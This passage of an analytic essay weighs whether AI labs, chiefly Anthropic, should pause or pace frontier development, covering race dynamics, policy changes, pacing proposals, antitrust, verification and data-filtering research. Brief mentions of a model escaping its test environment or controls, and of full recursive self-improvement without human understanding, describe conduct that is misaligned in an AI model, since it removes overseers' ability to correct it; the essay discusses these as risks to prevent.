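A lab that expects to use its lead well must first have one. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that even a lab with the purest motives could stay far ahead of the field, and Amodei's description of the race supports their doubt. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

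Even a team that could stay ahead would have to show that racing was the best use of its people and money. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to choose problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and point out that general capability is not neglected. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work on capability and 1,000 on safety. A lab that moves 100 people from capability to safety shrinks the capability workforce by 1% and grows the safety workforce by 10%. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that if some safety problems can only be studied on stronger models, safety researchers can leave building those models to the rest of the field.

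Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the staff Anthropic is reassigning to safety had worked on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), which are the areas that push the frontier forward.

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two uses of the same resources, but the best reply is that a lab's resources depend on what it sells. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A lab that fell too far behind could lose the income that pays its safety researchers.

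This is a serious problem for a lab that plans to hold back for years, but it is a weaker reason to race. A lab that spends one dollar in ten on safety has to earn ten dollars for every dollar of safety research, and it spends much of the rest on building and selling stronger models. Governments and charities can pay for safety research without that side effect, though the researchers they support may find it harder to get access to the strongest models.

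### What a release gives to rivals

A leading lab helps the labs behind it. When it releases a model with a new ability, rivals learn that the ability is achievable and can concentrate on matching it instead of spreading their effort over approaches that might fail. Investors learn that customers will pay for the ability and can fund any lab that promises the same.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic has significantly sped up the AI race. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at the company and left in the summer of 2026, says that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself, that Chinese developers advanced by distilling its models, and that it put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He doesn't estimate the size of these effects, and a former employee is better placed to describe Anthropic's intentions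 than to measure its influence on Google. Still, he saw up close how the company's policy changed. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

Long before AI, physicists worried about revealing what was possible. In the 1940s, Grace writes, Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some scientists sent papers to journals to prove they had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Such secrecy keeps information from rivals without requiring researchers to slow down, and an AI lab could likewise publish less while it continues building.

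A lab's silence about a new ability achieves less when several others are close behind and willing to release similar models, because rivals soon learn from one of those releases that the ability is possible. Keeping an ability secret from rivals also conflicts with warning the public about it. When Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, any competitor who read the announcement knew what to aim for.

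### A pause as a warning

Governments have reason to doubt a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), sceptics see such warnings as part of an effort to make AI products seem all-powerful. A company is more believable when it gives up something valuable, because a company that did not take the danger seriously would have kept it.

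In 2026, after Anthropic had written that the field needed a pause but that it could not pause alone, a proposal circulated for it to do so anyway. Anthropic would stop developing capabilities for three months and put all its resources into safety. It would state publicly that there was now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask other labs to join. This was meant to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had said they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs might carry on, but they could not catch up much in three months.

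The main evidence for the proposal is the reaction to Mythos. Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's federal office for information security, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Supporters of the pause think Anthropic's decision to withhold the model caused more of the reaction than the model's hacking skills did. The two effects are hard to separate because officials learned of both at about the same time. Officials did not yet know how much of its lead Anthropic had given up, because Amodei did not put his estimate on record until October. If the sacrifice impressed them, it was because they could see that Anthropic was not selling the model.

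Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks was a much weaker signal than the proposed pause. Rojas notes that the company's current models stayed available, so customers had no reason to notice the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released new versions of two models ten days before its stock-market listing, and that outsiders had only the company's word for the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% the morning the delay made headlines. The newsletter does not attribute the whole rise to the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, but it concludes that investors did not treat the delay as a cost. A government that looked only at the share price might well have taken the announcement for marketing.

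The proposed pause would be easier to see and harder to dismiss, since it would last longer, cover all capability work and be open to inspection. It would also hurt Anthropic much more. Supporters answer that the company's refusal of the Pentagon's demands eventually seemed to help its business. But that refusal did not make Claude any worse, whereas a lab that stops improving its models gives customers a reason to leave. Critics also doubted that other labs would follow, and warned that Anthropic could try this only once. If the pause failed, Anthropic would have lost part of its lead and would be less able to pause again.

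Amodei says that even six weeks is "very substantial" when labs are so close together. If so, a lab that pauses long enough to convince a sceptical government might lose its place at the frontier. That could still be worthwhile if the lab wants influence mainly to get governments to act. But if it also needs revenue to keep its safety work going, pausing is a gamble that the government will respond quickly.

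### If someone else would do it anyway

Some people object to building frontier AI even if their refusal would change nothing. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people who do it, though he did not call it fake. He said they see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as calling this a "hubristic gamble" and asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

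According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received stock, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He objected to the project itself more than to any misconduct he had witnessed.

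In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes his former colleagues' dilemma. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton chose to join METR and evaluate AI companies from outside. Zarkesh left partly for a different reason. He no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed, so he doubted the calculation meant to justify taking part.

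Philosophers have argued over this dilemma for decades. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes them, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall consequences, would tell him to take it. Williams thought this answer overlooked George's integrity. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, different from any they have for what others do when they decline.

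Anthropic's founders reasoned much as the utilitarian would, since they expected AI to be less dangerous if they took part. But George lowers the danger by working less eagerly than his replacement. A lab that wants to replace its rivals has to build strong models at least as fast as they do, and its presence speeds up the field, so its case for taking part is weaker than George's unless its extra care makes a large difference. Grace doubts that it does if superhuman AI systems would pursue unacceptable aims whoever built them, because the feelings of the people who switch them on would then matter little.

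Others seldom fully replace a person or company that holds back. Another engineer can fill Coxon's post, but perhaps not immediately or as well. If a whole company stopped, some of its staff and investors would move to rivals and some would leave the field. The argument that "someone else will do it" therefore excuses only the harm that others would have caused anyway.

Large projects also make it easy for each person to feel unimportant. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and most of them could truthfully say that it would have existed without them.

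People who stay can answer that those at risk care how great the danger is, not who is to blame for it. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, has said publicly that he stays because he hopes his research will lower the chance of extinction. This is a good defence for someone whose work mainly makes AI safer. It is less convincing for people who make the models stronger, or for the company as a whole, because they add to the danger they hope to reduce. Grace goes further and denies that AI researchers have any moral right to endanger the world. If she is right, a lab cannot justify the risk it imposes merely by showing that a rival would impose a greater one.

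A lab that relies on this comparison also has a motive to think badly of its rivals. Zarkesh says that Anthropic justifies much of its acceleration by its distrust of other developers, so viewing them more charitably would make the acceleration harder to defend. He found this in himself too, and realised how much he had been rationalising only after he left. Coxon also complained that the industry was too paranoid about OpenAI and China.

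Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, Benton wants outside checks and limits on the pace of progress, and Zarkesh wants the labs to trust one another enough to agree on a way to slow down. None of the three called on Anthropic to stop while everyone else carried on. But Benton warns that companies would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together. A lab that slows down on its own makes no agreement with its competitors, so it can start without waiting for legislators to remove that risk.

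## The case for slowing down only if others do

A lab can also promise to hold back only if its rivals do the same, or only while it is ahead. Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction shows the appeal of such conditional restraint. Each lab does best by copying the other, so both hold back if they trust each other and build if they don't.

In this game, the careful lab should hold back only if it is confident that its rival will too. Let q be the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. If the lab holds back, it loses 10 × (1 − q) on average. If it builds, it loses q + 6 × (1 − q). Holding back is better only when q is above 80%, so a lab that puts q at 70% should build, even though both labs would be better off if neither did. Grace invented the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little, but the game helps explain why supporters of conditional restraint care so much about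 written promises, laws and inspectors, all of which can raise q.

### What the companies have promised

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's Charter. The company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI kept the clause when it restructured in 2025.

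The Charter commits OpenAI to step aside only if the rival project about to reach AGI is careful. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's values qualify, and a company has a strong incentive to find fault with its competitors for customers.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

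Slowing down only if others do makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second model that might escape its developer's control adds its own danger, whatever the first one does. A company that promises only to stay stricter than a careless rival also lets that rival determine how low its standard can go.

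The conditions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally concerned its own models, not its competitors. Anthropic (2023) presented the first version as a public commitment to a framework that would evolve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the commitment as not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

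Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix lists three commitments on how it will respond to competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

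| Policy | Condition | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful project comes close to AGI first | Stops competing and assists it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but keeps them stricter than the rival's |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2025 | A model could cause a catastrophe and adequate safeguards are not ready | Does not train or deploy it |
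| Anthropic's version 3.0, when in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delays until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
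| Anthropic's version 3.0, when a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that Anthropic could match the safeguard at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

In a close race that includes a careless lab, none of these conditions requires Anthropic to delay. It will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead if, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. And a single competitor without a strong safety argument releases Anthropic from its promise to match careful rivals. Yet its earlier promise would have disadvantaged it most in this situation. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know which scenario applies.

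The policy still makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. Anthropic might judge that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and go ahead partly because others would create much of that risk anyway. Version 3.0 no longer bans going ahead in that case, but it requires Anthropic to publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to get governments to act. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the decision.

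### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused for safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. A later version of the policy, from July 2026, repeats this reasoning almost word for word.

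Here a company has written the selection argument into its rules. The argument does not rule out a pause shorter than the careful lab's lead, so Anthropic could have promised to pause in all circumstances for as long as its lead allowed. Its new commitment comes close to this, but applies only to highly capable models and only when there is clear evidence of a lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous and government action on safety was slow. Some of the safeguards it expected to need for later models might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require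 help from the national security community. A company that promised to pause until it had such security might never resume.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That could have misled outsiders about the risk. This is a serious objection to any pause that a company imposes on itself based on its own measurements. But the new policy does not fully solve the problem, because a company that wants to avoid a delay now has a reason to doubt that it is ahead.

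Critics took the change as proof that competition had eroded the promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development because*). *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review of the new text, concludes that the change broke promises. One reader commented that another company could now present itself as the most safety-conscious.

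Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal capacity. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have thought the company was making commitments it could not later drop.

Commenters on Karnofsky's post disagreed about how much readers were to blame for that impression. One cited an earlier text explaining such commitments, which said that a company would delay development if needed to get its safeguards ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where others were not delaying too. But the same text warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board.

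Karnofsky is probably right about the wording, but that does not fully answer the charge. Anthropic gained trust, and some of its recruits, from a promise that many people understood as unconditional. If the promise was always conditional, the company had offered less than it got credit for. The episode also makes its next promise less credible, which matters to a lab that wants rivals to rely on its word.

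In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026). It made some use of that freedom in November, when it delayed its next pretraining run. But competitors can't plan around a freedom to pause as they could around a promise, and a careful rival that would hold back if Anthropic did can't tell from it in advance whether Anthropic will.

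### What the labs' employees asked for

If pausing alone is too risky and labs cannot rely on each other's promises, they need some way to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition with 1,386 signatories from frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and Kaplan, OpenAI's Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They are not asking anyone to slow down yet, but they want the option to buy time and say the world currently lacks the means to do so.

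People with different views on slowing down can sign a request for tools. In the comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and says people must coordinate to slow it if they are to survive. Sutskever believes pacing can work only internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic values an American-backed effort partly for the sake of "the liberties of the free world", which suggests he and Gao see its purpose differently.

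The signatories may also mean different things by pacing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to refusing to fit a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. On this reading, a signatory could be happy with the speed of 2026 and object only to a sudden acceleration once AI automates its own research, though Gao asks for more than that in the comment.

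### Three steps and five principles

Amodei turned the request into a plan in his September essay. The first step is to embed evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

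For the third step, Amodei lists several levels of international cooperation. Countries could ban clearly dangerous uses of AI, test models together before release, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The hardest level is a broad slowdown or temporary halt, which he thinks is unlikely soon because compliance would be difficult to verify and a country might cheat.

In November he proposed five principles for American legislation, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

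1. Companies assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models. The authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the public risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
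4. A company waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. The authorities can block training or deployment of models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

The list goes well beyond release, which has received most of the scrutiny so far. A regulator could also stop a company from using a model internally. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, strongly agrees on both points.

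The fourth principle limits speed most directly. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers a wide spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used AI for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI", says that AI cannot yet do it, and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, would separate the two extremes and give human researchers time to study each new model.

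The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, has modelled the effect. Lifland reports that such a wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day trial wait stayed in force throughout the takeoff, it would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In the model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

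These are medians from very uncertain distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, postponing a training run can attract a lot of attention and still slow the frontier less than a routine rule about which model a lab's researchers may use.

People who otherwise agree on slowing down disagree about the fifth principle. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements about which models are safe enough, because risk assessment is in a poor state. He still thinks governments should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies. But he would rather control the field's pace by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An official who enforces a cap does not have to decide whether a model is dangerous, but the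 cap slows harmless research too.

### What the White House Accord binds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a joint commitment so far. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

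The accord has no legal force. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026). A signatory that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The measures concern how companies supervise themselves. They set no waiting period and no limit on training, and developers outside the six have promised nothing.

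The accord could still make pacing easier to introduce, since an auditor already inside a company can later check a limit on speed. But Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reply to Amodei's essay, that "whoever wins AI wins".

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together before any law requires it may violate the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research, would give only partial protection. Companies also have little official guidance. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes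 that the government withdrew its guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver, but accounts of its intended scope differ. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) says it would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes limited protection for developing safety standards together. Companies may well need a waiver to discuss joint limits but not to develop safety standards.

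Current and former officials have mostly answered the request about safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern, and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats.

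That precedent would help labs warn each other about a model that escapes its test environment, but it would not obviously help them agree on when to train the next one. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement covered technical information but not output or strategic plans. A promise by two competitors to postpone their best products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, even if their motives are good.

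Legislation avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says he would not rely on legislation alone because laws take time and AI is moving fast. The waiver is therefore mainly a way for labs to act before a law passes. A lab worried about the delay can also act on its own, or announce what it would do if others did the same, though it should ask its lawyers how closely such an announcement resembles an offer.

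### Protecting the leaders

David Sacks replied to the September essay by telling the labs to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which quotes him, adds that an audit costs roughly the same whatever the company's size, so a large company can easily afford one but a start-up may not be able to. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

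Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the manoeuvre as raising rivals' costs, in which a company voluntarily accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle called the politics of such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and preachers who both wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales. The article argues that Amodei plays both parts. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that expensive rules could also hurt open-source developers, who may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

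The suspicion is reasonable, because shortly before selling its shares to the public, Anthropic asked for rules that it had already begun to follow. But the argument is stronger against some of the five principles than others. Audits and evaluators are fixed costs, so they burden a small company more than a large one if the law covers both. Amodei would limit the law to companies near the frontier, which exempts most start-ups, but without a threshold nobody can tell which ones.

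A waiting period is harder to explain as a way to keep out competitors. It stops the company with the strongest new model from using it in research, while a developer well behind the frontier carries on as before and narrows the gap. It does protect the order among the leaders, since they would all have to wait. Townhall also complained in September that Amodei had not mentioned liability, a cost that grows with the harm a product does. His November essay explicitly endorses liability, which he would have had little reason to do if he were writing only to keep out competitors.

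Someone who profits from a rule may still be right that it is needed. Lawmakers can use the critics' argument to improve the rule by setting a high threshold, having the government appoint the evaluators, and refusing any exemption that lets competitors discuss prices or customers.

### Years of delay, and China

Lifland objects that Amodei's plan is too small. Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two of alignment work, but Lifland does not believe researchers are that close to knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China to slow down that long without losing its lead.

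The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The country should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and the group points to two designs for one, Plan A and Plan S. The United States should move to Plan B only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race to superintelligence. It would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

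This is conditional restraint between countries, but it begins with an unconditional step, because the United States would pause before it knew what China would do. Supporters of a lone pause ask roughly the same of Anthropic. A country whose lead is longer than the gap between its own companies can keep up such a pause for longer than a single company could, and it can stop its companies from overtaking one another in the meantime.

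Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would wait longer for the benefits. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safety work remains. If the work takes a year or two, American companies might be able to finish it before other countries catch up. If it takes ten years, rules that bind only American companies would use up their lead long before the work was done, and Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI would become a reason to seek a treaty.

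Each side also has to persuade China. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment it can buy. He has welcomed the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Chinese responses to his essay focused on the restrictions. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times calling pacing an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Alberto also attributes to President Xi Jinping the charge that pacing came from a "Cold War playbook". A government that sees pacing this way has little reason to accept inspectors, whatever its own labs would do.

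Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules for risks this large must also cover countries outside a democratic coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Beijing might be less inclined to see a broader body as an American project. But the body would also need support from Washington, where the president has told American companies that he does not want to slow down.

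In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, divides restraint into the caution of individual developers, coordination between them, and measures that limit what the incautious can do. AI systems could help with each, for instance by producing clearer evidence of danger or by monitoring an agreement. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which models are strong enough to help a lot with safety but too weak to overpower human safeguards. A slowdown would be most valuable at that stage, and it would not have to last until people had solved every problem by themselves. That makes it easier to imagine than Lifland's slowdown of many years. But people would have to recognise the sweet spot while they were in it, and trust the models enough to rely on their help.

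### How to check compliance

A postponed training run is easier to verify than a waiting period. An inspector can check for a postponed run by finding out what the lab's largest computing clusters are doing, but checking a waiting period requires seeing which model the researchers used, when and for what. Anthropic's version 3.0 includes a plan to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems. An evaluator with access to such records could check the wait fairly well, although there could still be disagreement about what the exemption for safety research covers.

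Limits based on capability are the hardest to check. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons capability, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If a company can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, an outside inspector will struggle to prove that it has.

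Inspectors need independence as well as access. Sacks says that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its other evaluator, $1 billion over five years. In its own rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports, Anthropic excludes any organisation with a financial stake in the company and warns against teams that depend entirely on work from AI companies. If the government licensed and paid evaluators, they would have less reason to please the lab, but they might feel pressure to please the government.

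Inspectors checking an agreement between countries would probably start with computing power. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a great deal of electricity and specialised hardware. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's inspectors look at the software.

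The more the labs agree to slow down, the sooner inspectors must catch a cheat. Suppose all the labs agree to work at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed and inspectors take four months to notice. The cheat makes four months of progress while the others make two, so it gains two months. That is enough to overtake an honest lab that began one month ahead, but not one that began three months ahead. If the labs had agreed to stop completely, the cheat would have gained all four months and overtaken both. A full pause is safe for the leader only if inspectors can catch a cheat in less time than the leader's lead, while a partial slowdown gives them longer.

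## Whether a lab can limit dangerous abilities and still keep pace

A lab that could remove only the dangerous abilities from its models would not have to fall behind or get its rivals to agree to anything. People who hope for this have different designs in mind. A lab can build a model that is weaker at everything. It can keep a dangerous subject out of the training data, so the model never learns it. It can train a model with all its abilities and withhold the dangerous ones from most users. Or it can build a system that answers questions but takes no actions.

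A generally weaker model is the best protection against unexpected dangers, because the lab does not have to guess which ability will turn out to be dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when someone asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot reason well enough to complete it. But a lab with nothing stronger than Opus 4.8 would no longer be at the frontier, which the selective designs are meant to avoid.

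### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Language models learn most of their facts from their training text, so a developer can keep a model ignorant of a subject by deleting the text about it before training. This is called data filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most thorough public tests of it in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch on different versions of the same data, so they could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

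The researchers wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on virology, genetic engineering and related topics. Experts wrote its questions to be close to the dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.

To build the filter, the team had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects. The strict filter deleted every document that contained two or more of the terms. A milder version did the same in the main stage of training, but in the final stage it deleted such documents only if a small classifier, trained to tell the risky subjects from general biology, also flagged them.

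Both versions of the filter removed 8.4% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, the strict version removed 9.4% and the milder one 5.0%. Much of the removed text was harmless. On one set of labelled documents, the word list flagged 98% of those about the risky subjects, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The team replaced the deleted text by repeating some of what remained, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

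| | No filter | Milder filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Risky biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing scores about 25% on the biology tests. The team had to drop many of the original questions because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. With the milder filter, the model lost half of its lead over guessing on the multiple-choice test, and about five-sixths when it could not compare the answers side by side.

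The milder filter lowered the general knowledge score by 0.1 percentage points, and the strict one lowered it by 1.7. Building and running even the most computationally demanding version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A frontier lab that could get the same result with equally small drawbacks would have little reason not to filter.

But these models had few abilities that filtering could have damaged. They had 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one got half the questions right on the standard biology test. They were not competitive with other open models of their size, and nobody had trained them to hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that deleting so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

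### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) from papers on the risky subjects. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model.

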